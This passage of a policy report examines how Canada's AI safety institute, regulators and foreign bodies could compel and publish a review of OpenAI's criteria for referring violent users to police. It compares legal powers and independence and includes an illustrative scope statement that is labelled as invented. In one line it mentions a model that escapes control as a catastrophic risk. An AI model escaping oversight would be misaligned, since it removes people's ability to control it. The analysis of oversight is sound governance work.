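Compulsory disclosure can also fail, especially when the government measures the wrong thing. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania made hospitals publish death rates for heart surgery. Dranove and three other economists found that hospitals responded by avoiding the sickest patients, who were likely to raise those rates. When American nursing homes had to publish some measures of quality, they got worse on measures they didn't have to publish. A law that judged AI companies only on the threats they missed could similarly push them to report thousands of harmless people to the police.

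A standard for when AI companies should refer users to the police is worth trying voluntarily before it becomes law. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies pilot different approaches, while companies under a legal duty may concentrate on reducing their legal risk. Bengio and colleagues write that most AI risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are making some practices legal requirements. Canada could let three companies use different referral tests for a year, compare how many harmless people and how many real threats were referred under each, and use the results to anticipate the effects of a law before passing one.

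But a trial needs a measure, a deadline and a published result, and OpenAI's commitments to Canada came with almost none of these. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report within about six months of making a commitment, describing what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. If Solomon had asked for such a report on 4 March, it would have been due in early September. He could also have said which legal duty he would propose if the report didn't arrive. That would have given him a response stronger than another meeting but milder than his harshest option.

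## What changes when the reviewer can compel answers?

When OpenAI gave no clear answer about its referral threshold, Solomon could ask again, complain in public or threaten a new law. A reviewer with compulsory powers has legal authority to demand documents, access or testimony and to penalise a refusal. It can set a deadline and seek a court order or a fine if the company misses it.

A body can have one of these powers without the others. In the table, the Digital Safety Commission is a regulator that the Canadian government proposed in June 2026. It does not exist yet. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The two state laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If a cell gives two figures for a fine, the maximum is the higher one.

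| Body | Demand documents | Gain access to models | Inspect premises | Order changes | Fine | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's institute | By agreement | By agreement, or as an ordinary user | No | No | No | Yes, within any agreement |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Yes | As an ordinary user, or with the company's help | Yes, in Canada | No, but can go to court | No | Yes |
| Digital Safety Commission (proposed) | Yes | No separate power | Yes, with a warrant or consent | Yes | 3% of global revenue or $10 million | Yes, except confidential and some police material |
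| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, including source code | No separate power | Yes, including withdrawal of a model | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Within confidentiality rules |
| State officials under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only the reports the laws require | No | No | No | $1 million a violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Yearly summaries |
| US federal government | By agreement | By agreement, up to 30 days before release | Not under its AI framework | Yes, through export controls | For breaches of export controls | At its own discretion |

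The EU has the best tools for examining a model. The Canadian proposal is stronger for questioning people and obtaining files, which matters more when a reviewer is trying to learn why staff didn't call the police.

### What Bill C-34 would require

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, contains the Canadian proposal. Marc Miller, the culture minister, is responsible for it. The bill would cover chatbots that are available to the public in Canada, can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, and have more users than a threshold the cabinet will set. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify.

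The bill would require a company to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content, such as content that incites violence or encourages killing or injury. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill does not require companies to search for harmful content, but a chatbot probably couldn't interrupt the right conversations without some kind of monitoring.

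British Columbia's premier had asked for a national reporting threshold with consequences for companies that ignored it. Under the bill, the Commission would have to issue guidelines setting a threshold for notifying the RCMP and covering what companies should send and how, but a company could disregard them without breaking the law.

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test is much looser than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk. It could include the user with long-running violent fantasies, whom OpenAI's test leaves out, and also a great many people who will never hurt anyone. The Commission could still choose narrower circumstances. It would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner first, and give the Privacy Commissioner its reasons for rejecting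 any recommendation.

The part of the bill closest to the institute's review is the "digital safety plan" that each company would submit to the Commission. The plan would have to describe the company's criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police. It would also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them, the circumstances of each, and the resources the company devotes to its safety duties. Solomon asked OpenAI for much of this information throughout the spring.

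The words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria would only have to say so. The plan would also leave out cases that staff reviewed and closed, as OpenAI's quarterly total does. The bill would require social media companies to report how much harmful content they moderated. It has no matching requirement for chatbots, though the Commission could add one by regulation.

Much stronger powers back the plan. The Commission could summon witnesses, take evidence on oath and demand documents as a superior court can. Its inspectors could search a company's computers and copy what they found. If the Commission had reasonable grounds to believe that a company was breaking the law, it could order changes, and the Federal Court could enforce the order. Making a false or misleading statement to the Commission would itself be a violation. OpenAI would have risked a penalty if O'Leary had wrongly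 told such a regulator that the company would refer the banned account today.

The size of the penalties matters too. Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion would lose $200 million in lawsuits if it handed over a damaging file. A $10 million fine wouldn't persuade it to hand over the file, but a fine of 3 per cent of revenue, or $600 million, would if the company thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of having to pay. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so the total could climb quickly. A court could also impose a larger fine, up to 5 per cent of revenue, for defying an order.

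The bill also addresses companies' fear that information they give a government will end up in court. Companies could mark trade secrets and confidential technical or commercial information, and most courts could then admit the Commission's copies as evidence only if the Commission had disclosed them in the public interest. This would give OpenAI limited protection, because plaintiffs could still demand the originals from the company, and the families are suing in California, where a Canadian rule of evidence would not bind the judge.

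Even with these powers, the Commission might not get the June 2025 file. It could use them only to check compliance with the new law, which did not exist when OpenAI banned the account and would not require police referrals. OpenAI could therefore argue that the file is irrelevant. The Commission could reply that it needs old cases to understand how staff apply the criteria in the safety plan, and a court would probably have to decide.

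### How soon could the powers exist?

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in the form it wants. Most of the debate has been about banning under-16s from social media and the definition of hate speech, and the chatbot provisions have had less attention.

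The regulator would need time to start work after the bill passed. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and a commission that does not yet exist. In a later post, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. If the bill became law in June 2027, an 18-month wait would end in December 2028, almost three years after the shooting.

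A duty to report threats would come later still, if at all. The bill requires the minister to begin a review within three years of that section taking effect, and the review must recommend whether to make police notification compulsory. Nearly all the details on police referrals are still to come. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness depends on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

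### Three years with the Privacy Commissioner

Canadian regulators with some legal powers have already investigated OpenAI. The federal Privacy Commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023, after somebody complained that the company had used their personal information without consent. The privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026, just over three years after the first complaint.

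The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes the investigators' methods. OpenAI's lawyers supplied long written submissions, including the results of internal evaluations. Investigators interviewed several employees, some of them at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they also tested ChatGPT as ordinary users in their own laboratory. They then sent OpenAI their preliminary findings and met with the company several times to discuss them. Apart from the testing, little of this resembles an AI safety institute's usual work, but much of it would suit a review of how staff handle dangerous users.

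The regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train its early models, had not obtained valid consent, and had released ChatGPT without fully dealing with privacy risks it knew about. They reached different legal conclusions from the same evidence. The federal office considered the complaint "conditionally resolved" because of changes OpenAI had made or promised. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because their laws have different consent requirements, and Quebec's conclusion varied by issue.

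Canada's Privacy Commissioner can compel answers but cannot order a company to change. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) says it must resolve complaints through negotiation and persuasion, though it can summon witnesses and compel evidence if a company won't cooperate. Unresolved disputes can go to the Federal Court. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne called that route "lengthy" and "expensive" in IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, and said the power to issue orders and fines would bring faster results.

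OpenAI nevertheless made firmer promises to the privacy regulators than to Solomon. None of its eleven commitments after the shooting had a firm date. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*, the company agreed to publish more about its privacy practices alongside the findings, add a notice for signed-out users within three months, and make several other changes within six. It also agreed to send quarterly reports until it had met every commitment. A reviewer can therefore get deadlines and follow-up without the power to order them. The possibility of court action must have helped, but so did three years of detailed findings, because it is easier to negotiate a specific remedy when the fault has been clearly identified.

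Some experts think this kind of settlement lets companies off lightly. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the privacy scholar Teresa Scassa describes it as the "you can't always get what you want" approach to privacy law. Dufresne (2026), in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, concluded that OpenAI's measures would address his concerns under federal law. Both views can be right, because the measures improve newer models but cannot undo how OpenAI trained the old ones.

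By the time the findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out, OpenAI had retired the early models that broke the law. Such an investigation doesn't have to take three years. On 15 January 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation into sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, and it published its findings about five months later, in June. That case involved a narrower question and only one regulator. A review of OpenAI's referral decisions could probably take closer to five months than three years if it kept to one procedure and one period.

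The Commissioner may lose this work before gaining the powers he wants. In June 2026, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which Fasken (2026), a law firm, describes as the third attempt in six years to reform Canada's private-sector privacy law. The bill would create powers to issue orders and large fines, but Gowling WLG, another law firm, notes that these would go to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would replace the Privacy Commissioner as the federal privacy regulator for private companies. BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"* reports that the new commission would also oversee the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), and that the Privacy Commissioner would keep his current role while officials set up the commission.

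### The European Union's powers over models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving an institute's type of review the force of law. Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Office suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a software connection or even to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 for breaking the rules, refusing information or access, or giving misleading answers.

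The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before it makes a formal demand for information, so a company that answers informal questions may never receive a formal demand. During the dialogue, officials can cite the specific legal article and fine they could use if it fails.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. The four months since then are very little time for a request, an evaluation and a contested fine, so it is too early to judge how the powers work against an unwilling company. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

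Like most institutes' work, the AI Act concentrates on models, which is a weakness for the Canadian question. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant. It requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot. If it does, a European regulator could ask whether OpenAI broke a duty to report, which Canada's institute can't do.

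### American states and an informal licence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may redact trade secrets and some other material from published documents, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

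New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account. One user's violent conversations fall well outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes control.

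At the federal level, by contrast, an executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

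After that, no developer could treat a government request as optional. The episode also shows that a government can find compulsory powers in laws that have little to do with AI safety. Export controls can keep a model off the market, but they don't let a reviewer question staff or read old case files. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release information about how the framework works. Without its criteria, nobody outside can tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one, or was released after only an informal conversation.

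### Expertise, borders and missing records

A reviewer who can compel answers still has to know what to ask for. Somebody who has never heard of OpenAI's safety summaries won't ask whether the staff who decide on referrals can see them. Asking for everything is a poor substitute, because someone has to read what the company sends. At two minutes a page, 500,000 pages would take eight people about a year. Canada's proposed regulator would have three to five members and would need to hire experts on age checks, child abuse images and hate speech as well as AI. It could recover its costs from the companies it regulates, so it may have more trouble finding those experts than paying them.

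The second difficulty is that OpenAI's headquarters, and probably most of the relevant records and staff, are in another country. OpenAI told the privacy regulators that they had no jurisdiction over its activities before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, because it had no offices or employees in Canada. It also argued that British Columbia's regulator and the federal one could not both have authority. The regulators rejected these arguments in their report, mainly because OpenAI served Canadian users and trained its models on Canadians' information, but a company can raise them again in court.

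A court case in British Columbia is testing how far such a power reaches. The province's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the demand, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Whether or not the challenge succeeds, it has already made compulsion slower than a voluntary answer would have been. Still, OpenAI has to give a judge its reasons, which it never had to do for Solomon.

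The province had less success when it relied on a request. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province filed its lawsuit in California, where the courts' authority over OpenAI is much harder to dispute. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* shows that judges can overrule a company's wish for secrecy. A lawsuit can therefore compel answers, but it is slow and the plaintiff chooses the questions.

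Bill C-34 would only partly solve the problem of distance. It treats remote access to a computer as entry to the place where the computer is, so an inspector with a warrant might search a company's files from Ottawa. It is unclear whether a Canadian warrant can apply to a server in California. The bill lets "a person in Canada" report problems to the Commission and ask it to keep their name secret, which seems to exclude a reviewer at OpenAI's San Francisco office. American courts generally won't enforce another country's penalties. In practice, the Commission would depend on the company's assets in Canada and the company's wish to keep its Canadian customers.

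The last difficulty is that no order can produce a record that doesn't exist, even if every court cooperates. OpenAI could not have told Australia about the Medicare breach in July 2026, whatever the penalty, because it had not yet noticed the breach. If a manager decides by phone not to call the police and nobody writes down the reason, a summons can bring that manager to a hearing, but the reviewer will hear only what the manager remembers, perhaps a year later and with a lawyer's help.

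A law can reduce this problem by requiring records in advance. Canada's Bill C-34 would make companies keep all the records needed to determine whether they are complying with their duties. But notifying the police would not be one of those duties, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to keep its notes on closed cases. The Commission should settle this by regulation before a company makes that argument.

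Keeping more records also puts privacy at risk. The privacy regulators criticised OpenAI for launching ChatGPT without rules for deleting personal information, whereas a safety reviewer wants old conversations kept so they can be judged again. A fixed retention period would be a reasonable compromise. Bill C-34 would already require social media companies to keep violent or terrorist content for one year after taking it down, and then destroy it. A one-year period would have preserved the June 2025 conversations until the shooting eight months later, but not until the Commissioner in a three-year investigation asked for them.

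### Should the institute have these powers itself?

Solomon's experience in spring 2026 supports Rosa's idea that a law could give the institute its own powers, since a statutory right of access would have shortened the negotiations with OpenAI. There is also a practical case for having the same people make the demands and read the answers, because a specialist who finds an odd result can then ask for the next document that afternoon, without having to persuade a separate regulator to ask.

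One argument for keeping the institute as an adviser is that enforcement powers could make its work harder. A body that can punish a company has to give notice, hear the company's side, follow rules of procedure and defend its decisions in court. OpenAI contested jurisdiction in the privacy investigation and is contesting a document order in British Columbia, so an institute with around $10 million a year could easily spend much of it on lawyers. OpenAI showed unfinished work to the British institute, but companies might be less willing to do that with a body that could fine them for it. An institute that had helped to design a safeguard would also be badly placed to judge it later.

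Bill C-34 implicitly leans towards the adviser model. Its provisions on inspections and information sharing do not name Canada's institute, but the Commission could involve it by making an agreement with federal departments, appointing qualified people as inspectors, or letting an inspector bring anyone needed to help. An institute researcher could accompany an inspector, explain the logs and suggest follow-up questions, while the Commission kept the authority and handled any lawsuits. The EU divides the work similarly, with independent experts who can test a model but have no power to withdraw it.

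Separating the adviser from the regulator does not fully protect candour, because a company will assume that whatever it tells the adviser may reach the regulator. For example, the US centre tests models by agreement, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the export-control order against Anthropic. A developer would find that connection hard to ignore when deciding how much to show the centre's testers.

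A written rule on what Canada's institute passes to the Commission would help, because companies would know the terms before they shared their files. The institute could follow the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which rarely took a member's case to the regulator. It could keep ordinary weaknesses confidential as long as the company had a date for fixing them, and go to the Commission if the company missed the date, misled the institute or left people in immediate danger.

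The adviser model seems better for Canada, but only if there is a regulator to advise. Until the Commission is running, perhaps in late 2028, an institute without powers would have no such regulator. The Privacy Commissioner could fill part of the gap. A police referral discloses personal information, so the Privacy Commissioner can already compel evidence about how OpenAI decides whom to report, and the institute could supply the technical questions. This would work better for people OpenAI reported without good reason than for people it should have reported and didn't, because privacy law mainly concerns the first group.

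## How independent is the reviewer, and what reaches the public?

Even with good access, the quality of a report depends on which questions the reviewers press, how bluntly they word the answers and who may read them. In Canada, those decisions are made by a small office inside the industry department, which advises the minister who ordered the review.

### Reasons to doubt the institute

Solomon's job includes persuading Canadians to use AI. In *Q&A* (Soltys, 2026), a BetaKit interview, he compared access to AI with rural broadband and with giving every schoolchild a pencil. Five days before the shooting, he told the House of Commons ethics committee (2026) that the national strategy had three pillars, "build, empower and protect", and began with the one about economic growth. The institute's purpose is tied to the same goal. In its 2025 briefing note, Innovation, Science and Economic Development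 Canada wrote that safety work would help build public trust, "which is essential for successful AI adoption and innovation". A finding that OpenAI misses dangerous users might protect the public but damage the trust the department wants to build.

Bias of this kind is more likely to lead an official, without being told to, to choose an easy question, soften "missed" to "could strengthen", or delay a draft until public attention has moved on. It rarely produces a false finding. Ministers can also make some conclusions awkward by announcing their own first. On 30 April, while the institute was still settling what it would receive, the culture minister, Marc Miller, called the affair "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity. Solomon said at the same event that the technology had flagged the case and human assessors had chosen not to escalate it. They may be right, but if the institute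 concluded that the assessors had applied OpenAI's criteria correctly and the criteria were at fault, it would have to contradict Miller.

The institute's dependence on companies gives it another reason to review them leniently. It will want OpenAI's help again next year, and other developers will notice how it treats OpenAI now. The new funding for evaluating models may increase this dependence, because the most thorough evaluations need unreleased models or models with safeguards disabled, which usually only the developer can supply.

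There is also some pressure to criticize OpenAI. The government wants Canadian AI companies to grow, and BetaKit has reported that the government is to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which competes with OpenAI. Solomon has also promised the public "accountability", so a report that cleared OpenAI might embarrass him. OpenAI could cite both facts to dismiss a critical finding.

### Does closeness help?

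Defenders of the arrangement can answer that the institute's staff are public servants with no stake in OpenAI. The company doesn't pay for the review, so unlike commercial auditors, they don't risk losing a client. Working closely with companies also gives the institute information. The UK AI Security Institute says this work gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Its tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards relied on regular contact with the company, and a more distant reviewer would probably have found less.

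The British institute has also hired people who used to work at the companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Former employees know which records exist and whom to ask for them, but they may also be judging old colleagues or hoping to return.

The defence is convincing about money, since Canada's institute doesn't need OpenAI's funding. It is much less convincing about access, because the institute can't review the referral protocol without OpenAI's files.

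Copying the British structure wouldn't solve this, because the British institute also sits in a department that promotes AI. The annual report of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) names two parts of the department as functionally independent, and the AI Security Institute is not one of them. The department counts business adoption of AI among its measures of success. The only indicator it lists for "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who report having come across potentially harmful content online, which a missed warning about a model would hardly affect.

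A few written rules would do more for the independence of Canada's institute than moving it to another building. The institute could commit to a publication date before it knows its findings, and give the minister the report without letting his office edit it. Canada already has a precedent in its Auditor General, who reports to Parliament instead of to a minister. The institute does not appear to have published any such rules.

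### A small institute beside a large one

The British institute has £66 million a year, roughly $120 million Canadian, and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Canada's institute started with about $10 million a year, and the government doesn't seem to have published a headcount. If the additional $50 million announced in June also covers five years, the Canadian budget will be about a sixth of the British one.

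Much of the Canadian money also goes elsewhere. The Logic reported at the launch that $27 million of the first $50 million was for CIFAR, to fund academics and help the national AI institutes hire scientists. That leaves less than $5 million a year for the government's own projects and the office that would negotiate with OpenAI. In September 2026, Solomon cited a $150 million government investment in an outside project, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build a safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). That is 50% more than the institute's two budgets combined.

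MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An underfunded institute may therefore produce falsely reassuring results even if its staff are excellent and entirely independent.

The gap matters less for police referrals. One person could reread a useful sample of closed cases in about a month, and comparing two versions of a protocol takes very little work. Canada's institute can probably afford the review that Solomon needs, provided it has somebody who knows how to assess threats of violence, though none of its published projects suggests that it does.

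### Three things "a report" could mean

Solomon has spoken both of advice to his office and of a report. The public would learn very different amounts from the possible results.

| Output | What the public gets | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the minister | Whatever the minister repeats | Whether his decisions fit the advice as he describes it |
| Published summary | The main conclusions, perhaps with a list of what the institute examined | Whether the conclusions answer the original question, and whether Solomon and OpenAI describe them accurately |
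| Full report | Methods, counts, refusals and limits as well | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions; outsiders can also repeat any test that needs only an ordinary account |

Officials can be blunter about a company, and about their own uncertainty, when their advice is confidential. A journalist could request the advice under Canada's Access to Information Act, but the Act allows the government to withhold advice to ministers and protects companies' confidential information, so the released pages might be mostly redacted.

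The value of a summary depends on what its writer chooses to include. Anthropic's description of its research speed-up as "less than two" was true but left out how close the call had been. If Canada's institute publishes only a summary, it should at least write the summary itself, because the minister's office and OpenAI both have an interest in the wording.

### The institute's own standard

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and lists five things they should disclose at a minimum. The paper is about testing models, but the five items are easy to apply to a review of protocols. The table applies them to Solomon's statement of 10 April that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols".

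| Item in the guidance | What Solomon said | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and context | "We will get accountability" | Which rules or decisions the institute would judge |
| Method | The institute was working on a report | Whether its staff would read documents, run tests or sample cases |
| Exact version examined | "All" of the protocols | Names and dates, above all for the rules in force in June 2025 |
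| Limits and uncertainty | Nothing | That access was incomplete, as he acknowledged on 30 April |
| Conflicts of interest | Nothing | The institute's place in his own portfolio, and its terms with OpenAI |

Solomon was not bound by this standard. He spoke at a party convention three months before the guidance came out, and the guidance is for evaluators, not politicians. Still, his statement contained little information by comparison. Nobody could check the word "all", which sounds like its most informative part, without a list of documents.

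The guidance also recommends reporting almost every numerical result with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the sampling. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. The interval would be the same if second readers agreed with OpenAI's staff on 83 of 100 randomly chosen cases. A later review that found agreement on 87 would not establish that the staff had improved.

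Some material should stay private. The guidance distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer, which may need the details of every weakness. For a referral protocol, the institute could publish the scope, the counts and the conclusions. It could share the exact criteria with the Privacy Commissioner and partner institutes, and would give OpenAI the individual cases that its staff had misjudged. When evaluators can't release a sensitive dataset, the guidance recommends that they describe how they built and checked it. The institute could do the same for a sample of users' conversations.

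### What a usable scope statement would contain

The following statement is an illustration. The public record shows no such review, and every finding and figure in the statement is invented.

> **Illustrative scope statement: review of OpenAI's referral protocol**
>
> The institute reviewed whether OpenAI's rules for reporting users to the police were sound, and whether staff followed them, from 1 January to 30 June 2026. It saw the protocol in force during that period, one earlier version, the structured criteria, the decision log and extracts that OpenAI chose from its training manual. It cannot confirm that it saw every relevant document. The institute drew 299 cases at random from 20,000 accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence without telling the police. Its readers concluded that staff should have referred three. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share is between 0.2 and 2.9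 per cent, or about 40 to 580 accounts. The institute also entered 20 invented conversations, 12 dangerous and 8 merely alarming. OpenAI's reviewers chose to refer 10 of the 12 and one of the 8, but these numbers are too small to give a reliable error rate. Citing litigation, OpenAI declined to provide the June 2025 case file. It also declined to make two managers available for interview. OpenAI replaced names and places in the case files with neutral descriptions and requested four cuts to this report. The institute accepted three, because the passages could have helped users avoid detection, and rejected one. The institute belongs to a department that promotes AI adoption, but it took no money from OpenAI. The minister received the report two days before publication and could not change it. The institute has high confidence that the written criteria cover threats with no stated date or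 target, and moderate confidence that staff applied them consistently during the period. It draws no conclusion about the June 2025 decision, or about dangerous users whom OpenAI's software never flagged.

A statement like this fits on about a page and would give an attacker almost no help. Nobody could credibly claim that the institute had seen everything if the refusals were in print. OpenAI might object that the paragraph makes it look evasive, but the institute could fairly print the company's reasons beside it.

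### How access turns into approval

Solomon told his audience that the institute had the protocols, not that they were any good. A listener can quickly take this to mean approval, but the institute can have the protocols without experts having examined them, and the lack of a government warning doesn't show that they are acceptable.

A company can benefit from that misunderstanding without saying anything false. Its sales staff could tell a school board that a government safety institute had reviewed its protocols. Its lawyers could argue that officials knew the referral threshold and didn't object. It might also gain time, because a minister who is waiting for a review has a reason to put off legislation, as Solomon did in April. If a company wants delay, a review that never ends could be more useful to it than a favourable one. OpenAI could benefit in these ways without having planned to.

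Companies can also describe institutes' findings in their own words. Much of what the public knows about the British tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards comes from a post by OpenAI. In it, OpenAI is fairly candid about the weaknesses but also reports the institute's favourable view of the repairs, and readers rely on OpenAI's account of both.

People may soon find it easier to mistake a review for official approval. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a 2026 consultation paper, lists a planned "Trusted AI Certification program" to help people and businesses identify responsible AI systems. A certificate normally means that a product has met a set standard, but the institute has no accepted standard for police referrals. The paper also warns that if labels on AI-generated content become common,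 people may assume that anything without a label is authentic. An institute that published only its worst findings would create a similar problem, because people would start to assume that any company it didn't mention had passed.

The institute could reduce the risk that people mistake its review for an endorsement by stating on the first page that it is not one, and by requiring OpenAI to agree to link to the scope statement whenever the company mentions the review. The institute should also correct anyone who overstates the findings, which is fairly easy with a company but much harder with the minister.

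### Could Canada share the work?

Ten governments don't each need to build a £66 million institute, because a small institute can contribute usefully to joint tests without paying for the whole exercise. Their international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, already runs such tests. The network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise in which Britain, Singapore and Japan led tests of AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and Canada took part. Canada's institute has also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a multilingual test.

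Countries need shared methods to interpret each other's evaluation scores. According to the UK AI Security Institute, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have agreed that evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it. In July 2026 the members also issued common guidance on automated tests, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

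Sharing evidence is harder than sharing methods. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should give the network some categories of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Canada would therefore sometimes receive a conclusion without the evidence behind it. When it relies on such a conclusion, it should say that it hasn't seen the evidence, because a single British finding repeated by ten governments would look like it had been independently confirmed by each of them.

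The Canadian government has backed two newer schemes. On 22 September 2026, Solomon said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and central banks coordinate financial rules. That board monitors risks and reviews how its members carry out agreed reforms, but its decisions don't bind them. A similar board for AI could spread good practice and embarrass members that fall behind, but only national governments would have any power to stop a release. When reporters asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed mainly to domestic legislation and the money for Bengio.

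In November, Canada signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to disclose their most capable models' abilities, limitations and risks. Canada's institute can now cite OpenAI's signature when it asks for access, which it could not do in April. But it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, and the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. Britain, which has the best-resourced institute of the three countries most involved in testing OpenAI, has not signed either.

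Some experts want smaller countries to go further without waiting for the United States. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a closed meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa where participants argued that "middle powers", perhaps led by Canada, should shape the rules together. Some feared that the United States was not acting in good faith. A coalition would offer AI companies a larger market than Canada alone, but it would still need access to those companies, which are mostly based in the United States.

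These schemes all focus on models, but a referral protocol may be easier to review jointly because OpenAI presumably applies much the same criteria in Toronto, Sydney and London. Canada, Australia and Britain could send OpenAI one set of questions and draw one sample of closed cases from all three countries. OpenAI could still refuse, but it would have to refuse all three governments at once. Each government could separately check how its own police handle the referrals they receive. Because their privacy laws differ, the governments would first have to agree on who could read the conversations.
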